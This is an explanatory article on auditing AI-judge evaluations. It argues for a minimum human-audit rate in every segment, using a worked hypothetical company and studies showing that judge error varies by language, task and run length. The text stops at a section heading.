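# Minimum audit rates per segment when an AI judge does most of the grading

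## Judges, audits and the gap between them

Evaluating an AI system means running it on many inputs and scoring the outputs. A short script can score a multiple-choice test, but free text, such as a reply to a customer, rarely has an answer key that a script can match. The dependable way to score free text is to have people read it. This is slow, so developers now give most of the work to a second language model, called a judge, which receives the output with scoring instructions and returns a number. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes judges as a dominant paradigm and a routine part of the pipelines developers use to choose between models.

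*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on personal computers, uses a typical AI judge. The judge is instructed to compare an agent's answer with the correct one, decide whether they match in meaning, and return a whole number from 0 to 5. Dividing this number by 5 gives the judge score, F, from 0 to 1.

The main reason to use an AI judge is its price. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes one cent as typical for a judge's score and 20 cents for a 30-second human review. At those prices, scoring 100,000 outputs costs $1,000 with a judge and $20,000 with human reviewers, who would need about 830 hours. Reviews that call for a specialist would probably take longer than 30 seconds each.

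An AI judge's score may differ from the score a person would have given. *AURA* (2026) states, "A judge's preference is not the same object as a human preference." Evaluators therefore have people review a small share of the outputs. Each review of one output, called an audit, yields a verified outcome, Y, which is also between 0 and 1. The evaluation treats Y as the truth, although human reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other, as Ao and colleagues concede. In *HippoCamp*, reviewers look at the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and the judge's output, and assess whether the judge's decision makes sense. The stated aim is to find out whether recurrent kinds of judge error could change the benchmark's conclusions.

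### The identity

For any single output, Y = F + (Y − F). Averaging both sides over a group of outputs gives the equation on which all the later reasoning rests:

true mean = mean judge score + judge gap

The judge gap is the average of Y − F. A negative gap means the judge is too generous, and a positive gap means it is too harsh. The equation holds regardless of the judge's quality, both for a whole evaluation and for any part of it.

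The evaluator has F for every output and so knows the mean judge score exactly. Y exists only for audited outputs, so the evaluator has to estimate the gap from the audits. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) turns the identity into an estimator by taking the mean judge score and subtracting the average amount by which the judge's score exceeded the human label on a labelled sample. The paper proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of judged and labelled outputs, provided that the labelled sample comes from the same population as the rest. Statisticians know the method as prediction-powered inference, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) traces to an article by Angelopoulos and colleagues in *Science*.

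### An invented company

A hypothetical company has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and produces 100,000 outputs a month. A judge scores all of them, and staff audit 2,000, an average audit rate of 2%. The company sorts the outputs into four segments by language and level of risk. A segment is a group that the company can define from facts it has before it decides whether to audit.

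| Segment | Outputs | Judge mean | True mean | Judge gap | Contribution to overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine English | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 | −0.01 | −0.0080 |
| High-risk English | 12,000 | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.04 | −0.0048 |
| Spanish | 7,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 | −0.0028 |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.0030 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.914 | 0.895 | −0.019 | −0.0186 |

The last column shows each segment's gap multiplied by its share of the outputs. The company sees only the outputs and the judge means, and it would have to learn everything to the right of those columns from audits.

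Ao and colleagues also used languages and risk levels in two cases they sketched as motivation in the first version of their paper. In one, a company compares support agents across languages with a judge that over-rewards wordy English and marks down concise replies in other languages. In the other, a judge rewards helpfulness even when a high-risk reply breaks policy. Unlike the judge in the first case, the invented judge is far too generous on Swahili, but the identity holds whether a judge scores too high or too low.

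It is tempting to read the Swahili row as a judge that cannot read Swahili. That may be so, but the numbers do not require it. Suppose every score is simply 0 or 1, for wrong or right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes such a judge by two rates: s, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and α, the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then

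mean judge score = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and subtracting this from θ gives

judge gap = (1 − s)θ − α(1 − θ).

The gap is thus the share of outputs that the judge wrongly rejects minus the share that it wrongly accepts, and it depends on θ as well as on the judge. If the judge is equally poor in both languages, with s = 0.926 and α = 0.861, its mean score is 0.92 on routine English and 0.90 on Swahili, as in the table. In English only 9% of the answers are wrong, so the judge makes few false acceptances, and its false rejections nearly cancel them. In Swahili 40% of the answers are wrong, and the judge accepts most of those.

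A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a good judge. This judge's gap on routine English outputs is only −0.01, yet it disagrees with the auditors on about 14% of them. Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* warns. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the auditors on 91% of routine English outputs without distinguishing right from wrong.

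With the same figures, most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* has one part that shrinks with more judge scores and another that shrinks only with more human labels. With 100,000 judge scores, the first part contributes a standard error of about 0.001. If judge and auditors disagree on 15% of outputs overall, 2,000 random audits leave a standard error of about 0.009 from the second part. Scoring another million outputs with the judge would therefore barely reduce the total uncertainty.

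### Why judge scores alone cannot settle a comparison

The gap between judge and audit can matter even when the aim is only to find the better of two systems. A judge that is too generous to both may still rank them correctly, but Ao and colleagues prove that nothing in the judge scores can guarantee this. Their proof uses just two hypothetical systems.

For each system the judge gives a score of 0 or 1 with equal chance. The verified outcomes differ:

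| | Y when F = 0 | Y when F = 1 | Judge mean | True mean | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Worse system | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

In world A, system 1 is better than system 2, and in world B the two are swapped. The judge scores are two streams of fair coin flips in both worlds, so an evaluator who has only those scores must pick system 1 with the same probability r in each, whatever rule they follow. The rule errs with probability 1 − r in world A and r in world B, and at least one of these is a half or more. So in at least one world the evaluator does no better than a coin toss, however many scores they collect. Letting the rule choose which system to run next, or when to stop, doesn't help, because those choices also depend only on the coin flips.

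The judge in this construction is very good by the usual measures. It ranks the outputs within each system perfectly. Across a pool with equal numbers of outputs from the two systems, its scores correlate with the verified outcomes at 0.97, with a mean absolute error of 0.10.

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) reports a hand check of 40 correctness scores from OpenAI's GPT-5, deliberately chosen to include high, middling and low scores. The paper found a correlation of 0.72 and a mean absolute error of 0.168, and concluded that the scores would serve as "comparative indicators, but not as absolute ground truth". That seems fair for sorting individual answers into better and worse. But those two statistics are not enough to justify ranking systems, since the judge in the proof beats GPT-5 on both and still cannot rank two systems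 whose true means differ by 0.2. Mean absolute error also ignores the sign of each error, so a value of 0.168 is compatible with any judge gap between −0.168 and +0.168 on the audited sample.

The identity shows exactly what a judge-only comparison takes for granted. Subtract it for one system from the same equation for another:

true difference = difference in judge means + difference in judge gaps

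Anyone who compares judge means alone assumes that the last term is close to zero. This is sometimes reasonable, for instance when comparing two nearly identical versions of one system that past audits have covered well. The proof shows that only audits can check this assumption. It is a worst case, though, and does not show that real judges behave this badly. How unevenly they err has to be measured.

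The argument applies equally to two systems and to two segments of one system's outputs. In the invented company, Spanish and Swahili have the same judge mean, 0.90, but the true mean is 0.86 for Spanish and 0.60 for Swahili.

### The advice to keep a minimum in every segment

If the gap is visible only through audits, someone has to choose which outputs to audit, usually by random draw. Each output has an audit probability, written π, set before the draw. In targeted auditing, an evaluator raises π for outputs that look uncertain, risky or informative, which can save a good deal of money. Targeting can also lower π to zero, or close to it, for outputs that look safe. If those outputs make up a segment, that segment gets no audits or too few to estimate its judge gap.

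Ao and colleagues warned against "never-audit segments" in the first version of their paper, posted in January 2026. In the companion to the November revision, they present this warning as advice to managers in section EC.6, on practical considerations.

Teams that use an AI judge should record each output's audit probability, π, along with the system that produced the output, the input, the judge score, whether the output was audited and, if so, the result. They should also record the rule that set π and any later changes to that rule. Audited outputs are a selected subset, so a plain average over them can mislead. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by using the recorded π to count each audited output 1/π times, so that it also represents similar outputs that nobody audited.

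The companion's second piece of advice is to keep a minimum audit rate within each segment, because a healthy average over the whole evaluation "is not enough if some segments are effectively skipped". The companion suggests defining segments by what the evaluator can observe at the time of the decision, such as task type, language, customer tier or risk tier. Each segment's floor, written p, is the lowest audit probability that any output in the segment may have.

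Managers should also track Y − F routinely to monitor the judge's accuracy. The companion recommends using its mean and variance for each segment, corrected with the recorded probabilities. The variance is useful because the mean alone can hide errors, as it would have for the judge with a gap of −0.01 on routine English, which was wrong there about one time in seven.

Ao and colleagues offer the second recommendation, to set and check a minimum audit rate for each segment, as advice and do not test it in an experiment. Their theorems require a positive audit probability for every eligible output. This rules out segments that can never be audited, but a single floor across all outputs meets the requirement, however small the floor or the segment. Their simulations use either one overall floor (0.1 in one set and 0.05 in another) or fixed audit rates, and their experiments on real data compare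 rules for choosing which labels to buy.

One of those experiments tests which of four combinations of model and prompt best identifies the intent of 385 customer queries from BANKING77, a public dataset in which each query has one of 77 intents. All four gave the same answer on 338 queries. Finding a combination within one percentage point of the best took about 28 labels on average when sampling only from the other 47 queries, and about 222 when sampling from the full set. Skipping the 338 is sound for choosing the best combination, because on each of those queries the four are either all right or all wrong. But without labels for those queries, nobody learns how often the shared answer was wrong. The invented company could pick its next assistant this way and still not know that four in ten of its Swahili answers fail.

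## How an average audit rate hides segments nobody audits

The invented company audits 2,000 of its 100,000 monthly outputs and reports an audit rate of 2%. That figure is a weighted average:

average audit rate = sum over segments of (share of outputs × audit rate in the segment)

Suppose the 2,000 audits fall like this:

| Segment | Share of outputs | Audits | Audit rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
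| Routine English | 80% | 1,500 | 1.875% | 1.5% |
| High-risk English | 12% | 400 | 3.33% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 7% | 100 | 1.43% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | 1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 2,000 | 2% | 2% |

An even spread would have given Swahili 20 audits. The company spent them elsewhere and the average did not move.

The average audit rate doesn't determine the rate in any of the four segments. An average of 2% is compatible with any rate from 0 to 2.5% in routine English, and with any rate from 0 to 100% in Swahili, since 1,000 of the 2,000 audits would cover every Swahili output. Raising the average helps little, because it guarantees a segment at least one audit only when there are more audits than outputs outside that segment. The company would have to audit more than 99,000 outputs before it could tell from the average alone that anyone had read a Swahili answer.

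The same arithmetic applies inside a segment. Even with an audit rate of 3.33% in high-risk English, there may be some kind of high-risk question that nobody has ever checked.

### How a segment ends up with no audits

An obvious way to save reviewers' time is to send them only the outputs that the judge scored low or was unsure about. Errors that the judge makes confidently then never reach a person, and there can be many of them. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, asked judges which of two answers was better and recorded the probability that each judge attached to its verdict. OpenAI's GPT-6 attached a probability of 0.9 or more to 41% of its errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench, two public sets of answer pairs. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 53% and 68%. A rule that reviews only verdicts below 0.9 would miss all of these. (Li and colleagues passed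 the unsure verdicts to a stronger judge, not to a person, but a confident error escapes either way.)

Such a rule can also skip most of a segment. In the same study, three judges checked 200 general responses for invented facts, with no reference text. They matched the human labels 53.5% to 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. One of the three, JEV, is a commercial judge that returns probabilities and no text. Its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all.

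Auditing the outputs on which two judges disagree doesn't reliably solve this, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, checked how three other judges had answered on JEV's 84 most confident errors. Of the three judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated JEV's mistake, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent.

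A score trigger is recognisable because no audited output has a judge score above the threshold. The segment may appear to have enough audits, but their results can be misleading about whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient. The judge from the earlier calculation scores every answer 0 or 1 and accepts 92.6% of right answers and 86.1% of wrong ones. It rejects 100 of the 1,000 Swahili answers, and about 44 of those are right. If reviewers see only rejected answers, the audited gap is +0.44 and the judge looks far too harsh. The true Swahili gap is −0.30, because the judge also accepted about 344 wrong answers.

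*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a real review that was one-sided in the same way. A language model reviewed only the answers about Indian financial regulation that a strict scoring rule had failed, so the review could find only answers that the rule should perhaps have passed. The review had to be extended to all the answers that the rule had passed before the paper could estimate how often the model rejected them.

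More audits of the same kind do not help. Ao and colleagues prove that when judge scores decide what people audit, a plain average of the verified outcomes can converge to a wrong value even with unlimited audits. Inverse-probability weighting cannot correct the average here, because 900 Swahili answers had no chance of being audited.

A segment can also go unaudited by chance. If each output has a 2% chance of being audited, a segment of 50 outputs gets no audits with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. For 1,000 outputs the probability is about two in a billion, so the company can rule out chance as the reason none of its Swahili outputs were audited. Chance matters more in small segments, and segments shrink quickly when an evaluator divides outputs by several attributes at once. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated an evaluation that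 sorts an AI agent's runs into 48 cells by length, type of task and number of tool calls. They counted a cell as covered if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the covered cells held 21% of the runs under evaluation, and with 4,800 labels they held 80%.

When a segment gets no audits by chance, its outputs still have recorded audit probabilities above zero, and the segments that get no audits change over time. If the same segment keeps getting no audits, the cause is something other than chance. For a segment with 50 outputs a month, the chance of getting no audits falls from 36% in one month to 5% over three months.

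All of this assumes that the audited items are drawn at random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a human audit of 10% of the items its judge had labelled, five times the company's rate. The audit took the first rows of each list, and one list was sorted by category. The audit of that list therefore covered only one category, and nobody checked the judge on the two categories that ranked highest after the paper adjusted for the judge's precision. In a case like this, the audited row numbers form an unbroken block from the top of the file.

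A missing reviewer is harder to notice. The draw may select Swahili outputs, with a recorded probability of 2%, when nobody on the staff reads Swahili. Those outputs then sit in the queue without a verified outcome, or the audit tool replaces them with outputs that someone can read. If it replaces them, the company completes its 2,000 audits on schedule and the records show nothing unusual. Comparing the number of outputs drawn with the number of audits completed for each language would reveal the problem.

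This is probably a common cause. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly use AI judges for languages with little digital text but still validate the judges mostly in English.

The survey calls human validation essential for these languages. Content moderation has had the same shortage. The Media Leader, a trade publication, reported on researchers who read the transparency reports of six large platforms from mid-2023 to autumn 2024. X, LinkedIn and Snapchat listed no human moderators for several official EU languages.

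Privacy rules have a similar effect. A contract might let the judge process a customer's conversations but forbid staff to open them. Every output under that contract, in any language, then has a judge score but no verified outcome, and hiring more reviewers would not help.

Finally, a segment may be newer than the audit rule. If the company wrote "audit 2% of English and 2% of Spanish" and launched in Swahili a month later, Swahili outputs have no chance of being audited, although nobody decided to exclude them. A summary built from the audit records won't reveal this, because it will have no Swahili row. The company has to identify the segments from the list of all outputs, then count the audits in each.

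### What remains without audits

Inverse-probability weighting works because an output with audit probability π contributes (Y − F)/π when someone audits it and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is π × (Y − F)/π = Y − F. When π = 0, the weight 1/π is undefined, and the output contributes 0 in every draw.

The software will not report an error, because the sum includes only audited outputs, all of which have positive audit probabilities. It leaves the Swahili gap at zero, as if the judge were exactly right there. On average the company would get an overall mean of 0.898 instead of 0.895, a difference that is small only because the segment is small.

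Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that more evidence from judges cannot make up for missing audits without outside calibration. For a judge that accepts or rejects, the earlier equation, mean judge score = sθ + α(1 − θ), holds for every θ from 0 to 1 if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often (s = α). So if a judge accepts 90% of Swahili answers, it's possible that all of them are right or that none are. The proof covers any number of judges and repeated prompts, because the whole pattern of their votes could also be the same for right and wrong answers. Assuming that judges accept right answers at least as often as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

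Medical researchers call this problem extreme verification bias. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes 82 hypothetical patients who each have two scans for lung cancer. Doctors take a biopsy from the 61 with at least one positive scan and from none of the other 21, so nobody can tell how many of the 82 have cancer or what share of cancers the scans catch. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* notes that a correction becomes possible once at least one patient with a negative test gets the definitive test, but in its simulations, the standard corrections were inadequate when false negatives were few. A single audit therefore makes an estimate possible, but the estimate may still be poor.

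What the evaluator can still report is a range. Ameur and colleagues divide the evaluation into a part where the labels and judge scores determine the true rate and a part where they do not. Write ν for what the known part contributes to the overall mean, and ρ for the unknown part's share of the outputs. The mean of the unknown part lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so

ν ≤ true mean ≤ ν + ρ

If the data contain no information about the judge's accuracy on the unsupported tasks, a narrower range can't be justified without a further assumption. In the worked example, the supported tasks contribute 0.445 to the agent's score and the unsupported tasks make up 0.20 of the total. The score is therefore between 0.445, if the agent fails every unsupported task, and 0.645, if it passes them all. The true score is 0.525. Extrapolating from the agent's short runs gives 0.431, which is below the lower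 limit.

### A narrow range for the whole and none for the segment

The company's three audited segments contribute 0.889 to the overall mean, and Swahili makes up 0.01 of the outputs. Ignoring sampling error, the overall mean must therefore be between 0.889 and 0.899. No Swahili outputs were audited, so the mean for Swahili alone could be anything from 0 to 1.

A company that wants only the overall figure could defend leaving Swahili out, because the extra uncertainty of 0.01 is about as large as the standard error of 0.009 that remains after 2,000 audits. This is harder to defend if the company has to rank two versions of its assistant whose true means differ by less than 0.01, because the unaudited answers could reverse the order. It is also harder to defend as Swahili's share of outputs grows. At 10% of outputs, the range would be 0.10 wide, and the average audit rate could still be 2%.

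A precise overall mean can hide poor service in a small segment. Swahili-speaking customers receive 400 wrong answers a month, and the overall mean would not reveal even a collapse in their service. If the true Swahili mean fell from 0.60 to 0.10, the overall mean would fall by 0.005, roughly half a standard error.

### Borrowing the gap from similar segments

A manager could reasonably object that nobody believes the Swahili mean could be 0 or 1. The judge gap is −0.04 in both Spanish and high-risk English, so the manager might assume about the same gap for Swahili and report 0.86.

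Borrowing the gap from another segment works only if the average of Y − F is the same in Swahili as in that segment. In the invented company the averages differ, and the borrowed figure is too high by 0.26. As the earlier calculation showed, the averages can differ even if the judge's error rates are the same in both segments.

A more careful analyst would borrow the judge's error rates instead. With s and α from routine English, the Swahili mean comes out as

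(0.90 − 0.861) / (0.926 − 0.861) = 0.60

which is correct, because the example gives the judge the same error rates in both languages. Ameur and colleagues derive the error of this method when the rates differ. In the notation used here it is

[θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(α′ − α)] / (s − α)

where s′ and α′ are the judge's true rates in the new segment. Borrowing is exact only if the numerator is zero. The denominator here is just 0.065, so small differences grow about fifteenfold. If the judge accepted wrong Swahili answers two percentage points more often than wrong English ones, the estimate would be off by 0.12.

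The company also doesn't know the English rates exactly. Its 1,500 routine English audits would include about 135 wrong answers, which gives α a standard error of 0.03. Raising or lowering α by 0.03 moves the Swahili estimate from 0.60 to 0.26 or 0.73. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that using borrowed error rates produced biases of up to 0.245 and never recovered the full ranking in 250 runs. Random audits of each agent kept the bias below 0.003.

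Borrowing a correction sometimes works. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a correction to the judge scores of one AI system and checked whether it held for four others, treating GPT-5's scores as true. It held for three, but for the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. Their check needs verified outcomes from the system being tested, and the company has none for Swahili. They also point out that a correction can pass on average and still be wrong within subgroups.

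So the company cannot test the manager's assumption of 0.86 without auditing some Swahili answers. Once it has audited a few, it can statistically pool the results with evidence from other segments. Auditing 2% of every segment would have covered 20 Swahili answers, and with a true mean of 0.60, about eight of those would be wrong. If 0.86 were right, eight or more wrong answers would appear only about 0.4% of the time.

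## Evidence that judge errors cluster by language, task and length

An invented gap of −0.30 in Swahili proves nothing about real judges. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, however, people and judges scored the same outputs in different languages, on different criteria or in agent runs of different lengths. Few of these studies report the judge gap. Most report how often judge and people agree, or they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

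kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own share of "right" and "wrong" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Like raw agreement, kappa does not measure the judge gap. The invented judge with the same error rates in both languages has a kappa of about 0.07 in each, but its gaps are −0.01 and −0.30. A low kappa is a reason to distrust the judge's scores in a segment, but it does not show whether they are too high, too low or right on average.

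### Language

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison across languages. It collected riddles that native speakers had written about their own cultures, and native speakers marked the answers from 28 model configurations. Two AI judges, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, marked 25,370 of the same answers from 57 communities, each defined by a language and a country. Each judge's overall kappa with the native speakers was 0.83 or 0.84, but kappa ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

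That spread is too wide to be due to chance. The sample averages about 445 answers per community, and if the true kappa were the same in every community, sampling error would probably spread the 57 estimates only from about 0.75 to 0.9.

Some of the Swahili shortfall may come from the riddles and not from the judges. Kappa tends to fall when right answers are rare, and Swahili was among the eight hardest communities, where models answered between 4% and 14% of riddles correctly on average. A judge that marks 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly has a kappa of 0.90 if half the answers are right, but only 0.76 if one in ten is. (Nguyen and colleagues stratified their sample by score, which may have softened this effect.)

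The two judges erred in both directions. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each judge also rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference answer, compared with about 5% of the answers that native speakers had simply marked correct. The more common kind of error in a community depends on its mix of answers, so a Kenyan team could not tell from kappa alone whether its scores were inflated.

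Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, gave judges a much simpler task, which was to decide whether a model had complied with or refused a request to write an article about a false claim. The requests were in eight languages, and a native speaker of each language labelled the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched these labels 90.1% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 89.9%. Agreement within a language was typically above 85%, but it was "notably lower and more variable" for Igbo, spoken mainly in Nigeria.

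The overall figure would have done little to reveal a problem in one language. Each language supplied an eighth of the responses, so 90% overall could mean 90% in every language, or 94% in seven and 62% in the eighth. Khan and colleagues then used Llama to judge 669,280 more responses, 83,660 of them in Igbo.

*JuICE* (2026) set judges the harder task of finding cultural and linguistic errors in long responses. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked faulty passages in 1,050 responses and checked further candidates proposed by two language models. They confirmed 7,470 errors in total. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it flagged were confirmed errors. The six best judges each found between 36% and 72% of the language mistakes, but only 19% to 31% of the cases where cultural context was missing.

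The number of errors also depended on the language. The 150 Bengali responses written for Bangladesh contained 1,734 errors, while the 150 English ones contained 815. A judge that found half of them would miss about 870 errors in Bengali and about 410 in English. *JuICE* warns against reading its country scores as direct measures of how well judges understand each culture, because the mix of errors differs. The warning is fair, but a company that relies on the scores has a problem in Bengali whether the cause is a worse judge or worse outputs.

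### Judges compared only with each other

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess 356 English responses and their machine translations into five other languages on six criteria, such as safety, helpfulness and warnings. The study used no human labels, so its results show how consistent the judges are but not which judge is right.

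The type of content mattered more than the language. For requests about violence and similar harms, Krippendorff's alpha on the safety criterion ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. (Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but works for more than two raters.) For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages. Raw agreement there was still 74% to 79%, which would look respectable on its own. Unlike the other judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe.

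If a response is either safe or unsafe, then when two judges give opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong. Pairs of judges disagreed on about 26% of the English safety verdicts in regulated fields, so their average error rate must have been at least 13%. Judges that agree can still both be wrong. In *CulturalRiddles*, the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared each judge's verdicts on the same response in different languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts on the regulated-field responses matched across languages about 80% of the time. A translation can change the meaning, but some of the mismatches are probably errors that depend on language alone. GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts matched 100% of the time, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because it gave all of those responses the same verdict.

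### Length

The sharpest reported contrast concerns AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) is a collection of more than 1,300 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's steps on a task. Experts judged whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself needlessly, and the benchmark compares 12 judges with these labels. Ameur and colleagues quote an analysis that sorts the trajectories into thirds by length and gives each judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it accepts (s in the earlier equations):

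| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

On long runs, the AER judge rejected more than four out of five successes. Suppose that 30% of both short and long runs succeed and that the judge never accepts a failure. By the earlier formula, the judge gap is then +0.05 on short runs and +0.25 on long ones. Unlike the invented judge in the Swahili example, this judge is too harsh, so an agent that takes more steps to succeed would look worse than it is. Using one correction for all agents can fail for the same reason.

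Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier secondary analysis of the benchmark's public data and did not rerun it. They also say the figures do not show that length alone causes the drop. The longest third includes capped trajectories, presumably runs that hit a step limit, and long runs may involve harder tasks or weaker agents. Sensitivity is calculated only from successful runs. If these are scarcer among long runs, as seems likely, the last column is based on far fewer than a third of the labels.

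*AgentRewardBench* reports that judges given a simpler representation of the run can agree better with experts. This is consistent with long records overloading the judge, but it doesn't test that explanation.

Longer interactions also allow errors that no single message reveals. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An analyst read the full transcripts and listed recurring problems. In one batch, the automatic quality check caught 2 of the 9 that were confirmed. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei rate the judge as better at catching faults visible in one message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than faults that span several turns, such as an item the customer never ordered appearing in the cart.

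The judge's notes suggest that it can detect such faults, despite the catch rate of 2 out of 9. It described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its instructions offered only three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The check that could block a release did not use those scores. The low catch rate is therefore good evidence about that company's pipeline but weak evidence about the judge's ability. Anyone who relied on the pipeline's verdict would still have been unaware of the missed defects.

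### Task and criterion

A judge can also be reliable on one question and much less reliable on another about the same output. Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, built a benchmark of conversations in which an assistant juggles several goals, such as booking a flight and a hotel. One of the authors checked 2,880 decisions by the judge, by default Claude Sonnet 4, in 100 of the conversations:

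| What the judge decided | Decisions checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a goal's status had changed | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| How goals depended on each other | 650 | 96.8% |
| Whether an unprompted suggestion had support in the conversation | 190 | 95.3% |
| Whether an unprompted suggestion was useful | 190 | 81.6% |
| All | 2,880 | 94.0% |

The two bottom criteria apply to the same kind of reply, and the same person checked both, so the difference of almost 14 percentage points must come largely from the question. The difference hardly shows in overall agreement, which would be 94.9% without the weakest criterion. If agreement on usefulness had been 50%, no better than a coin toss, overall agreement would still have been 92%.

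The range is even wider when the criteria concern feelings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 conversations on 21 dimensions. In each conversation, one person shares a problem and another offers support. Agreement between the judge and the experts' median rating, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the dimensions, with a median of 0.60. Weighted kappa counts a near miss on the rating scale as partial agreement. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites this range to argue that a single agreement figure cannot justify replacing human raters. Kim adds that even high agreement does not establish that the judge and raters are measuring the same thing.

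### Studies that find high and even agreement

Other results favour the judges. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to judge stereotypes in responses to tasks that involved completing sentences, assigning people to roles and writing longer passages. Two authors labelled 150 of the same responses. The judge's kappa with them was 0.76 to 0.82 for whether a response contained a stereotype, and 0.81 to 0.88 for the type of response, such as a refusal or a direct answer. Their kappa with each other was 0.83 to 0.90. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the judge is not a significant source of error.

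The studies with weak segments also contain many strong ones. Khan and colleagues found no cause for concern in seven of the eight languages in the study of false claims. Three of the four *ATOD* criteria reached 94% or more. Overall, the judges in *CulturalRiddles* agreed with native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with each other. A language or criterion picked at random from these studies would usually be one where the judge does well.

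Weak segments are a minority, and it is hard to guess them all in advance. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that judges fail outside English or on any other broad category. Catalan and Belarusian ranked highest in the riddle study, though neither is among the languages with the most text online.

### What small samples can show

*Redirected, Not Removed* used 50 labelled responses for each of its three tasks. A kappa of about 0.8 from 50 responses has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a true difference of 0.2 between two tasks could easily go unnoticed. The study also covers nine types of bias, including caste, religion and health, which leaves about 17 labelled responses for each. The results support good agreement across the three tasks combined, but the judge could still do poorly on one type of bias.

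A small audit can show that a judge does badly on a segment more easily than it can show that the judge does well. If the invented company audits 20 Swahili answers and the judge is right on all of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since a judge with that rate would get 20 in a row right about one time in twenty. If 45 of 50 audits agree with the judge, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from 79% to 96%. Zhang, Wang and Lei give an interval of 6% to 55% for the ordering agent's 2 out of 9, which is reason to doubt that the check catches most problems but is too wide to show how many it misses.

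When many small segments are compared at once, one of them will look bad by luck. In the empathy study, each dimension's kappa estimate comes from 50 conversations. If the judge's true kappa were 0.6 on all 21 dimensions, the lowest estimate would still tend to be near 0.4 and the highest near 0.8. The observed range of 0.17 to 0.86 is wider, so the dimensions do differ. But their exact order is unreliable, and the lowest-scoring dimension would probably score higher in a second sample.

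### When people disagree with each other

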